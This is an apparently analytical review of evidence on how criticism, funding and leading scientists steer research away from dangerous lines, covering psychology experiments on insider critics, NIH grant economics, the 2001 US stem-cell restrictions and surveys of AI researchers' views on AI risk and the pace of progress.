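People might reject outside criticism to protect their own group, or because they follow a social rule that one should criticise only one's own side, which they would also apply to other people's quarrels. The difference matters for steering research because most of the people who award grants and write laws are outside the field in question. If they follow the rule, they too will prefer to hear criticism from a supporter, but if people only protect their own group, a supporter will have an advantage only within her field.

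*Rules of engagement* (Adelman and Verkuyten, 2019) compared the two explanations during the European argument over refugees. In the first study, 808 ethnic Dutch people read about a man who had put up a poster in the city of Gouda. He had either a Dutch or a Middle Eastern name, and the poster blamed either the Dutch or refugees for "the problem". On a seven-point scale, agreement with the Dutch-named man averaged 3.75 when he blamed the Dutch and 2.96 when he blamed refugees. If people had been protecting their own group, they would have agreed with him more when he blamed refugees. Agreement with the man with the Middle Eastern name averaged 3.21 when he blamed refugees and 2.92 when he blamed the Dutch, a marginally significant difference. Overall, people agreed more with a man who criticised his own side (d = 0.36).

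The comparison isn't perfect, because the story described both men as born and raised in the Netherlands, and readers had only a name to connect one of them with refugees. Still, the results for the man with the Dutch name suggest a problem for scientists who criticise a neighbouring field. When an immunologist warns the builders of synthetic cells, even other immunologists may think it isn't her place to do so.

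In a preregistered 2021 experiment by Thürmer and McCrea, participants could punish a critic at some cost to themselves. Bystanders punished outside critics, and the effect was even larger when the criticism concerned a group they didn't belong to. The psychologists had expected group protection, in which only people who identified strongly with the criticised group would punish the critic.

Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025) then extended the experiment to Canada, China and Japan in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, testing 2,207 people after outside reviewers had approved the plan. Each participant read four comments, two about her own country and two about another. One comment called the people of the country "dim-witted". After rating each comment, she decided how many lottery tickets to give its writer, up to twelve, in a draw for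 a prize worth about 50 US dollars. She received five tickets herself plus half as many as she gave, so if she gave the writer none, she missed out on six.

People in all three countries took criticism of their own country worse from a foreigner than from a compatriot. Across the five measures, the effect (d) in the whole sample ranged from 0.19 to 0.32, well below the earlier figures. The comparison is rough because every participant in this study read both kinds of critic, so d describes differences within each person. If those differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.32 means about 63 per cent of people found the insider's comment more constructive and 37 per cent the outsider's. The table gives d for two of the measures.

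| Measure | Canada | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country criticised: how constructive the comment seemed | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Own country criticised: lottery tickets given | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Another country criticised: how constructive the comment seemed | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Another country criticised: lottery tickets given | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Canadian and Japanese participants objected to outside critics even when the criticism was of a third country. Chinese participants found such comments less constructive and more threatening than the same comments from an insider, but they were no angrier, thought no worse of the writer and gave about as many tickets. Thürmer and colleagues conclude that the Chinese participants were mainly defending their own group. But people who identified strongly with their country did not consistently react more strongly, in China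 or elsewhere, which would be surprising if they were defending it.

A Canadian funder who resembled these participants would give slightly more credit to a supporter's warning, even though she had never worked in the field. There is less reason to expect this from a Chinese funder. The speaker's identity would not matter very much in either case. By the study's estimate, it explained about 2 per cent of the variation in how constructive people found a comment, and 1 per cent or less in each of the other measures.

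Two psychologists, Thürmer and McCrea, have produced much of the strongest evidence, so more replications by other teams would be useful. *Beyond motivated reasoning* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2018) reported hostile reactions to criticism from outsiders, and the only replication listed in an online atlas is their own 2021 experiment. The basic preference for criticism from insiders is better supported, because Dutch, Australian and American teams have all found it.

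### How insiders lose their advantage

People aren't always more receptive to criticism from insiders. *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) reports three experiments in which people who felt their group was under threat were no more open to criticism from insiders than from outsiders. The threat made them suspicious of the insider's motives. Reminding people of the importance of dissent and free speech made criticism more persuasive despite the threat.

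Researchers are likely to feel threatened when campaigners want to ban their work or legislators want to cut their grants. They may therefore be most willing to listen to a supporter before the public has noticed the danger. This is a guess based on experiments on other kinds of groups, but it counts against having campaigners raise the alarm before supporters try to persuade researchers.

In *Keeping it in-house*, Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005) found that people thought it less appropriate for a member to criticise the group in front of outsiders. Tan (2016) reviews other limits on insider criticism in *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect*. Insiders lose their advantage if they seem weakly attached to the group or have only just joined it, and people receive their criticism less well while the group is in open conflict with another. Listeners also react more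 negatively to an insider's criticism when they believe other members will see their responses. Tarrant and Campbell, in *Responses to within‐group criticism*, found that people judge a critical member more harshly if she has previously broken the group's norms.

On this evidence, resigning is an awkward way to warn colleagues. Someone who leaves a laboratory and explains why in a newspaper seems less attached to the group and is addressing outsiders, so her former colleagues have two reasons to resent her, though she may still persuade legislators. A doctoral student may be the first to notice a hazard because she does the experiments, but she is also a newcomer, so she might do better to take her concern to a senior colleague than to raise it with the whole field. Because an audience affects how people respond to criticism, private conversation also looks better than a conference debate,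 where everyone can see who agrees.

### Changing what people do

People can resent a critic and still do what the critic wants. In *Who says we are bad people?*, Rabinovich and Morton (2010) measured how criticism of a group affected its members' behaviour. Critics from outside the group were more effective when they blamed its character than when they blamed its circumstances, but for critics from inside the group, it made no difference which they blamed. In the third study, blaming the group's character helped outside critics only when other outsiders were watching how participants responded. People seem to have acted partly because they worried about how their group would look.

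*They Have a Point*, a 2024 paper by Ireland, Turner and colleagues, mentions an earlier experiment by Rabinovich and Morton, in which outside critics did more than insiders to change people's intentions to act for the environment. The 2024 study tested both attitudes and intentions in 827 students in the United States. European American, African American and Latino American students read an interview in which a man, either a member of their racial group or an outsider, made three criticisms of the group. Some outsiders softened the criticism by praising the group first, and others by criticising their own race as well. The table shows how favourably students rated the comments, on a scale from 1 to 7.

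| Speaker | European American students | African American students | Latino American students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 4.16 | 3.88 | 3.83 |
| Outsider | 3.67 | 2.40 | 2.44 |
| Outsider who also criticised his own group | 3.56 | 2.79 | 2.60 |
| Outsider who praised the group first | 4.36 | 3.24 | 3.61 |

Criticising his own group did not reliably help the outsider, although it had helped in earlier experiments on nationality. Praising the other group first worked better. According to the paper's summary, praise failed among African Americans, but their ratings rose from 2.40 to 3.24. This improvement was statistically significant, though the outsider still rated below the insider. Only about 40 African American students read each of those two versions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers also did not test an insider who praised the group first. In earlier work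 by Hornsey's group, praise helped insiders as well, so it may help any critic without removing the insider's advantage.

Ireland and colleagues then asked students how willing they were to do something about the problem, for example by volunteering for an organisation that prevents drug abuse. Neither the speaker's race nor softening the criticism made a significant difference. Students thought much less of an outsider's comments than of an insider's, but were apparently about as willing to act on them. This doesn't directly contradict Rabinovich and Morton's finding that outside critics benefited from an outside audience, since the American students filled in an online questionnaire and had little reason to think that people of another race were watching them.

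Other evidence favours insiders. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2024), in *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism*, cite their earlier research on criticism at work, in which people less often accepted comments or changed their behaviour when the critic was an outsider. That research was about criticism of individuals, not groups. Thürmer and McCrea also found, in five experiments with 656 participants in total, that people who had read an outsider's criticism neglected their assigned task to argue with it.

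It remains unclear whether inside or outside critics are better at changing behaviour, and the advice to outside critics conflicts. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which people took outside criticism better when it was concrete, as in "Italians talk loudly", than when it described a trait, as in "Italians are noisy". But Rabinovich and Morton found that outsiders had more effect when they blamed the group's character. A campaigner who wants researchers to like her should perhaps talk about particular experiments. If she wants them to worry about their reputation, a harsher message to a wide audience may work better, although it may also make researchers feel threatened and so make things harder for critics within the field.

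### How much applies to scientists

The participants in the experiments described here were mostly citizens, students or members of online panels. None of the experiments was designed to test scientists, engineers or people who award grants. Tan mentions one study that grouped students by faculty or course, which is perhaps the closest parallel to rival disciplines.

Liang and colleagues used a setting closer to a workplace. They asked 452 people online to imagine working for a firm called Sun Group, which had just bought a smaller firm called Moon Group. Over coffee, a colleague named Alex criticised Sun Group's culture and leadership. Participants found the criticism more negative (d = 0.71) and thought less of Alex as a person (d = 0.47) if Alex had come from Moon Group. In a second experiment with 587 people, the effect persisted even when participants read that the merger was meant to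 combine the two firms' know-how. The researchers left out another experiment, which had found no significant effects, because many participants had failed its comprehension questions.

Alex worked for the same employer as everyone else by then and still counted as an outsider. Tan used an even more trivial division, grouping people by whether they overestimated or underestimated the number of dots in a picture, and they still tended to prefer criticism from their own group. Researchers who share a discipline could therefore treat a rival school as outsiders. A supporter may have an advantage when she criticizes work in her own part of the field, but not when she criticizes dangerous work in another part.

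The effect may also be smaller among scientists. The comments in the cross-national study were insults about whole nations, and nobody could check them. Warnings about research, like the one about mirror bacteria, usually concern particular experiments and come with evidence. Scientists have some training in judging claims separately from the people who make them, though no experiment here shows that it helps. They also have much more to lose. A participant could punish a critic by giving up six lottery tickets, while a scientist who takes a warning seriously may have to give up years of work. That loss may well matter far more to her than who delivered the warning.

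Suppose the effect did carry over fully to decisions, with a d of 0.3, and that scientists' readiness to drop a line of research follows a bell curve. If an outsider's warning would persuade 20 per cent of them, the same warning from an insider would persuade about 29 per cent. If the outsider would persuade only 5 per cent, the insider would persuade about 9 per cent. That is nearly twice as many, but more than nine-tenths of the field would carry on.

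The experimenters kept the words constant to isolate the effect of the speaker, but in real disputes supporters and critics seldom use the same words. A supporter who wants the technology to succeed will often ask her colleagues to give up less than a campaigner would, and they may agree with her for that reason alone. If a field rejects a campaigner's call for a ban and accepts a supporter's proposal for a short pause, the intergroup sensitivity effect might have played no part.

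Supporters can also use their standing to back someone else's criticism. Rösler and colleagues describe research in which people were less hostile to criticism from an outside expert on vaccines when members of their own group openly embraced it. A biologist who thinks a campaigner's criticism is right could similarly reduce hostility to it by telling other biologists so. She would need to know the field well enough to recognise a sound criticism, but would not have to think of it herself.

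## Statistical studies of funding and research direction

A scientist who fully accepts a supporter's warning may still keep her topic because her switching cost is too high. This cost is the payment she would need, or the loss she would have to bear, to work on something else. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) provides the most direct estimate, based on how scientists respond to targeted offers of money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

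### The price of a new topic

Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but the agency also calls for work on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and typically sets aside two or three million dollars for each call. Myers knew how much money each call offered, which scientists applied and what they had published before. From this, Myers could estimate how much more money it takes to attract scientists to subjects further from their previous work.

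To measure distance, he used the algorithm with which the US National Library of Medicine finds related articles. It identifies the topics in two documents, such as a scientist's earlier papers and the text of a call, and scores their similarity as

Σ (λ₁ × λ₂) / f

where the sum runs over all topics. For each topic, λ₁ and λ₂ grow with the number of times it appears in the first and second documents, and f is its frequency in the literature as a whole. Suppose a pair of documents uses two topics equally often, but one is a hundred times rarer in the literature. The rarer topic then adds a hundred times as much to the score, so sharing "Zika virus" counts for far more than sharing "cell". The algorithm misses some of what makes a move hard, since two projects can have the same vocabulary and need different equipment.

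In his appendix, Myers illustrates the scale with a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. He picks three projects its authors might have done next, spaced about one standard deviation apart: a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. He estimates that a scientist would need four times as much expected NIH funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from her earlier work, even though an outsider would call all of these projects virology.

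"In expectation" means the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. If a scientist has a one in five chance of winning $1 million, her expected funding is $200,000. The NIH could quadruple that to $800,000 by raising the grant to $4 million or by raising her chance of winning to four in five.

Money also matters much less than familiarity when scientists decide whether to apply, and most scientists hardly consider most calls. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

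In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a London School of Economics blog summary written before the paper came out, Myers (2019) estimated that changing a scientist's work by 30 per cent would cost roughly $4 million. This was more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. At that price, changing the work of fifty scientists by the same amount would cost $200 million, although the money would also pay for their new research.

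He also mentioned that changes of this size are common, which is odd if they cost so much. Scientists probably often move because they have become curious about something, met a new collaborator or run out of ideas. The $4 million would then be the price of moving someone who has no such reason. If so, persuasion can lower the price, because a biologist who has come to think her topic is dangerous, or that her colleagues no longer admire it, already has a reason to leave.

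Equipment is one obstacle to changing research direction, since a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. The others are specialised knowledge, habits of thought and a liking for one's own subject. Myers knew of no grant that simply pays a scientist to change her laboratory's focus, and funders nearly always want research for their money. Supporters who want colleagues to abandon a dangerous line of research could ask a philanthropist to fund such grants.

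The estimate may be too high or too low. NIH staff told Myers that they often issue calls to fund areas in which they have no active grants. If scientists avoid those areas because they find them dull or hopeless, some of the extra money compensates them for the topic rather than the distance. But Congress also influences the choice of topics, partly at the urging of disease charities and other lobbyists, who tend to favour areas with good scientific prospects.

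In the published paper, Myers concludes that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than make up for the added cost. This conclusion is less settled than the switching cost, because the abstract of his draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), described the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as quite similar.

### Whether the change lasts

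Myers studied how targeted grants affect the researchers who win them by comparing winners with equally good applicants who lost. NIH reviewers grade applications by scientific subject, but the applications then compete for money by disease, within the budget of an institute such as the National Cancer Institute. One of two equally good applications can therefore go unfunded because its institute happens to have less money that year.

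Grant winners published more than comparable unsuccessful applicants, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years. The most obvious explanation is that the winners returned to their old interests once the money ran out, or the gap may have closed because some unsuccessful applicants found other funding for the topic they had proposed. Under either explanation, one grant did not produce a lasting change of direction.

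Changing the terms of a grant seems to do even less. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics a hypothetical grant and varied its size and length. With larger or longer grants, researchers cared less about speed, which suggests that much of the racing in science is for money. Longer grants also made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. These effects were small, and a grant's terms had more effect on who would apply. A funder could offer longer grants to encourage researchers to slow down and think about hazards, but this would probably have little effect.

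All of these prices are probably higher than needed to discourage research, because the NIH wanted scientists to move to a particular topic, while someone worried about a dangerous line only needs them to leave it. Suppose a scientist would need half a million dollars to move to the nearest safe topic and four million to move to the one a funder prefers. If she can choose where to go, half a million is enough. Letting scientists choose helps most when the dangerous line is a small part of a large field, but it doesn't help much with a scientist who has spent her career on the dangerous goal and has no close substitute for it.

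### The stem-cell restrictions of 2001

In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which gave American biologists a reason to switch to related topics. These cells come from early embryos and can develop into many kinds of tissue. Researchers destroy the embryo when they derive a new line, a population of cells that they can keep growing in the laboratory. The Dickey-Wicker amendment already barred federal funding for derivation. Bush's policy also barred it for research on any line derived after 9 August 2001, so scientists who relied on federal grants had little use for new lines. Some older lines remained eligible for limited federal funding, and anyone could still use private or state money. The government lifted the restriction in March 2009.

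The objections had come mainly from religious and political groups, and most scientists in the field disagreed with them. The episode therefore shows what happens when outsiders use a field's largest funder to restrain unwilling researchers.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used difference-in-differences to estimate how the announcement affected American stem-cell research. This method compares the change in the affected group with the change in a similar group that the policy did not affect. Simply comparing American research before and after the announcement would be misleading, because the field was only three years old and growing almost everywhere, and the attacks of 11 September came a month later. Suppose that the number of American papers on stem cells rose from 100 to 130 a year, while the number in a comparable field rose from 100 to 200. If stem-cell research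 would otherwise have doubled too, 130 papers is 35 per cent fewer than expected, even though the number grew.

They compared stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a process by which cells silence particular genes. RNA interference was also a breakthrough of the late 1990s, but the policy did not directly affect it. For each field they chose important early papers, then traced which later papers cited them and where the citing researchers worked. The method assumes that the two fields would have developed alike without the policy. Nobody can test this directly, and moral controversy might have put some Americans off stem cells even if Bush had done nothing.

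American research fell 35 to 40 per cent behind the expected level. Most of the decline came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities made up nearly all the lost ground. Furman and colleagues concluded from interviews with scientists that elite institutions had found other sources of money. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners also fell less, since a partner in a country with looser rules could do the forbidden part of the work. The decline lasted at less prestigious American universities, where researchers had neither advantage.

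### Which research declined

The policy mainly discouraged the derivation of new stem cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, sorted 993 papers by subject and calculated each country's share. The table gives the American share before and after the announcement.

| Research | 1998–2001 | 2002–2005 |
|---|---|---|
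| Deriving new stem-cell lines | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| Turning stem cells into other cell types | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Medical applications | 25.0% | 32.7% |
| All human embryonic stem-cell research | 22.2% | 29.7% |
| RNA interference | 47.4% | 39.4% |

The American share of derivation nearly halved, while the American share of everything else in the field grew. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the figures for RNA interference suggest that other countries were catching up in biology generally. If the derivation share had fallen in the same proportion as the RNA interference share, it would have been about 20.8 per cent, but it was a third lower than that.

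Only 94 of the 993 papers concerned derivation. The percentages are consistent with counts as small as 2 out of 8 in the first period and 5 out of 36 in the second, so a few papers could have changed the result. Still, the decline was in the subfield where one would expect it, and Moon and Cho found that Americans published significantly less on derivation in 2002–2005 than their share of the whole field would predict.

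Moon and Cho's figures for the whole field are harder to reconcile with the work of Furman and colleagues. Both teams compared stem-cell research with RNA interference, but in Moon and Cho's counts American stem-cell research as a whole gained ground on it. The results may differ because the teams counted different things. Moon and Cho report that earlier researchers had found that the United States seemed to fall behind when they counted every paper citing the first major stem-cell discovery, but not when they counted papers that derived or used the cells. A paper can cite that discovery without being about embryonic stem cells. The shortfall of 35 to 40 per cent found by Furman and colleagues is therefore an estimate for American work that built on certain early papers, and it may not match the fall in stem-cell research itself.

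As the American share of derivation papers fell between the two periods, China and the United Kingdom each raised their share by about 17 percentage points and South Korea raised its share by 8. The American decline did not last. The United States had 24 per cent of derivation papers over the whole period from 1998 to 2008, so after falling to 13.9 per cent, its share must have risen above 24 per cent in the last three years. Much of the rise came from joint papers, which Moon and Cho credited to every country involved. Germany's law was stricter than American policy, but by working with foreigners, German scientists published about as much on derivation as scientists in permissive Sweden.

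Deriving stem cells and studying how they develop involve similar cells, methods and equipment, so researchers can move easily from one to the other. The American figures therefore fit the idea that researchers readily leave a line of research when they can get funding for a closely related topic. But because the figures are for whole countries, they can't show whether the same people moved or new researchers chose the permitted topics.

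### The decade as a whole

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, followed the field to 2010 and found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. Americans contributed to 34 per cent of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same as their share in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem-cell research.

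A total for the decade would hide an early decline, though. By their count, scientists had published 1,847 papers on these cells by 2010, but only 42 of them in the five years after the first major study in November 1998. Even if the restriction had prevented half of the American papers in those years, the total would hardly have changed. Vakili and colleagues saw a brief lag at the start. They and Furman's team therefore agree that the field recovered, and disagree mostly about how much weight to give the years before it did.

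State governments did a good deal to bring about the recovery. Several began funding the research from 2005, and in 2007 the states together provided $250 million. After that year, the number of papers rose steeply in states that had started early and declined in states that never funded the research. California alone produced 30 per cent of the American papers. States with strong laboratories were probably more likely to offer money, so the funding may not explain all of the increase.

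Foreign partners also helped. Almost 30 per cent of American papers on these cells had a co-author abroad. American stem-cell scientists worked with people in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Vakili and colleagues also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil, where several people described American reluctance as their chance to make a mark in the field. In the displacement calculation, seeing such an opportunity could lead others to replace more work than the Americans gave up.

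Bans seem to have had a larger effect than the American funding limits. A scientist could not get around a ban by finding a private donor. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, with restrictive laws or strong cultural objections. Together they produced 28 per cent of the papers on other stem cells and 25 per cent of those on RNA interference, but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic stem cells. However, the comparison is between countries, not before and after a ban, and scientists in a country whose public wants a ban might have avoided the work anyway.

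### When a leading scientist dies

Prestigious researchers might steer a field without giving or withholding a grant. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for this influence by examining what happened after such researchers died. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents die. Earlier tests had given little support to the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. Azoulay and colleagues thought elite scientists might matter more in ordinary research, where the evidence rarely forces anyone to concede.

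They started with a list of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States and picked out the 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used the same similarity algorithm as Myers to find the subfields around each scientist's last papers. They also used difference-in-differences, comparing these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist had not died. The timing of a death has little to do with the state of a subfield, particularly for the 185 scientists who died suddenly.

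After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and everybody else published more. A draft from 2015 put the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6 per cent. The researchers were surprised that the people who stepped in were mostly newcomers from other fields rather than rivals already in the subfield. The newcomers drew on a different body of literature, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

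Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to shut newcomers out. Outsiders apparently stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist in her own field, and most of the new entry was in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Fewer outsiders entered after a scientist's death when her main collaborators held positions controlling funding or publication. This evidence only suggests that collaborators could keep outsiders out, but such power would resemble John Tate's over American physics in 1939.

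This is good evidence that incumbents affect who works on a topic and with what ideas, but weaker evidence that they could turn a field away from danger if they tried. The scientists in the study mostly kept people out of an approach they had built, perhaps without meaning to. Persuading one's own followers to give up that approach is a different and probably harder task. The high citation counts also suggest that deference had been keeping good ideas out, so a supporter who uses her prestige to discourage a hazardous method may scare people away from valuable work close to it.

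The evidence on scientists' deaths may be more useful for predicting what happens when a scientist leaves a field. If a worried scientist leaves in protest, newcomers who never knew her may take her place, and they may not share her worries. The effect might be smaller than after a death, because she can still criticise them. Azoulay and colleagues studied the life sciences, where most people work in small and fairly independent clusters, and they caution against applying their results to other fields. A field with a few enormous teams, such as high-energy physics, may respond differently.

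### Paying and withholding

A funder who pays for a new topic tends to attract researchers whose work was already close to it. Those most devoted to a dangerous line of research are the least likely to apply. Withdrawing money from that line affects everyone who depends on the funder, including people who would ignore a warning. It also saves the funder money, though in the stem-cell case state governments spent money from some of the same taxpayers to offset the withdrawal.

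Neither method had a lasting effect by itself. Targeted grants changed what winners published for four or five years, and the stem-cell restriction held back American work for perhaps two or three years before it began to recover. But even a short delay can be worthwhile, and the NIH could presumably have kept its winners on the new topic for longer by renewing their grants.

Withdrawing funding is also harder on people with little power, such as technicians, than on famous professors, who can find other donors. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH grants lapsed temporarily while they awaited renewal. In the two years around the gap, they cut their spending by more than 20 per cent in an average month and by over 90 per cent in the worst. Most of the cut was in payments to employees, and it was smaller where the head of the laboratory had other grants. These lapses were caused by delays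 in paperwork rather than attempts to steer research, but a researcher who loses her money for political reasons still has the same expenses.

The cheapest plan would probably be to refuse money for a narrow line of research and offer it for the closest safe topics. The United States did this by accident. Scientists could not get federal money to derive or study new stem cell lines, but they could get some to study old ones, and American work on the permitted topics flourished. This would be much harder where the safe and dangerous work are nearly identical, since a researcher could take money for the safe work and do the dangerous work instead.

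All of this evidence comes from academic science, and most of it from counting papers. Myers points out that university scientists mostly choose their own topics with little supervision. A company can move an employee to another project, so her attachment to the old one matters less, and the company's own investment and expected profits matter more. None of these economists estimated what it would take to make a firm give up a promising product. Papers are also a poor measure of what firms do. Moon and Cho cite a researcher who blamed low American output partly on the funding restrictions and partly on a shift of scientists into the private sector, where they had less reason to publish. If many scientists moved, the early fall in papers overstates the fall in research.

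The studies are even less informative about restrictions that scientists support. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to evade a funding restriction most when the topic is exciting, other money is available and they reject the reasons for the restriction. All three conditions held for stem cells. Scientists may be less inclined to evade limits they helped to write, such as the rules on informed consent. The later US pause on funding for some influenza experiments is closer to those limits, because some scientists had asked for it. If researchers agree with a restriction, fewer of them will look for a donor or a foreign partner, and displacement should be lower than it was after 2001.

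Newcomers who did not share the field's opinion could still undermine this, because the first two conditions would hold for them. Studies of the deaths of leading scientists show that outsiders enter a subfield once its most respected people are gone. A supporter who gives up a dangerous line might therefore do more good by staying in the field, where newcomers would face her disapproval, than by moving to a distant one.

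## Surveys and publication studies of what researchers value

If scientists are less likely to evade a restriction they agree with, anyone hoping to steer a field needs to know how many of its members share the worry behind the restriction. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers about such worries since 2016. Its latest results appear in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

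### How fast AI should go

The survey's most relevant question is what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". That is the 2023 wording, and Portfolio describes the 2024 question in much the same terms. The table compares the 2023 answers, from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, with the newer ones. Portfolio gives only the total for both slower answers (34 per cent) and the share for "much slower", so the 25 per cent for the other slower answer is the difference between them.

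| Preferred pace | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | about 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38.4% | 34% |

About a third of researchers wanted slower progress both times, but the share who wanted it much slower nearly doubled.

The 2023 question also included the instruction to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". This removes the worries about careless rivals and displacement, so a researcher could consistently answer "much slower" and still refuse to slow down her own laboratory. The question is also about AI as a whole, so it wouldn't show whether someone who wants faster progress in general might be glad to see one dangerous line of research dropped. The third who chose a slower pace could therefore be larger or smaller than the group that would support discouraging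 any particular line.

In 2024, 72 per cent of respondents said society should give safety research more or much more priority, about twice as many as wanted slower progress. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports 49 per cent in 2016 and 69 per cent in 2022, so most of the growth came before the recent rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, also found broad agreement about safety research and disagreement about speed. This contrast is consistent with researchers, like funders, finding it easier to add something than to give something up, and more safety research might bring some of them grants.

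### Who replied

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. With so few replies, a modest difference in who responded could change the result considerably. If researchers who wanted slower progress were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 20 per cent, rather than the 34 per cent found among respondents.

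The response rate had been higher in 2023, at 15 per cent, when AI Impacts paid people to take part (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). AI Impacts checked that round for bias and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check couldn't show whether people who replied had different views on AI from those who didn't, because nobody knew what the second group thought.

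The survey team also thinks it heard from too few people at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences it drew on. These are the researchers most proposals for slowing AI would affect, so having too few of them in the survey is a serious weakness.

Another reason for caution is that Grace has argued publicly for slowing AI down, so she has an interest in finding that researchers agree. The results on speed, at least, don't look tilted in her favour, since as many people wanted faster progress as slower.

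### Prompted and unprompted worries

In the survey's best-known question, respondents estimate how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2024 the median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent the year before. The average was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because some people gave much larger numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

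Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks that questions like this give respondents the idea they are supposed to measure. AI Impacts invited him to take part in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the wording affected who was in the sample as well as what they answered.

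AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on its methods that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four different wordings. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of the wordings and 10 per cent for the other, so it's unlikely that one clumsy phrase produced the result. This doesn't answer Dietterich, though, because all four wordings asked about extinction or something close to it.

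Researchers at University College London asked an open question instead. Portfolio reports that only 3 per cent of the more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed named existential risk as their main concern. The two surveys reached different people by different methods, and their results are compatible, since a researcher can think extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still worry mostly about something else. Both numbers are useful to a supporter who wants to warn her field, because the 3 per cent are the people most likely to raise the subject themselves and the 51 per cent might at least listen when somebody else does.

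Wording made an even larger difference elsewhere in the 2024 survey. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. The survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap between these similar-sounding questions. The gap is a reason for caution in quoting a single percentage from such a survey as the opinion of AI researchers.

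### Which research worries them

Supporters of AI need to identify specific risks before they can decide which research to discourage. Respondents to the 2024 survey rated their concern about things that might go wrong over the next thirty years. Eighty-three per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes. Between 69 and 72 per cent had this level of concern about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality, and 46 per cent had it about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These worries call for different kinds of restraint. A researcher who fears deepfakes might want colleagues to stop publishing methods for cloning voices but have no objection to larger models.

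For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research, in which AI systems would do the work of building better AI systems, as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth. That fits the argument that people closest to a technology see its hazards first, but company researchers also have reasons to believe that what they are building is powerful. Twenty-five prominent researchers can't represent the whole field, and researchers may call a kind of work dangerous without being willing to stop it.

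In a newer poll, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 authors of AI papers more directly about slowing down. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40 per cent thought people should slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, perhaps the same one, in which more than half wanted to slow or stop it. With only 103 people, the 40 per cent could be wrong by nearly ten points either way even if Cybernews had picked them at random. The result also doesn't prove that opinion has changed since 2024, because AI Impacts asked which pace would make people most optimistic, not what anyone should do.

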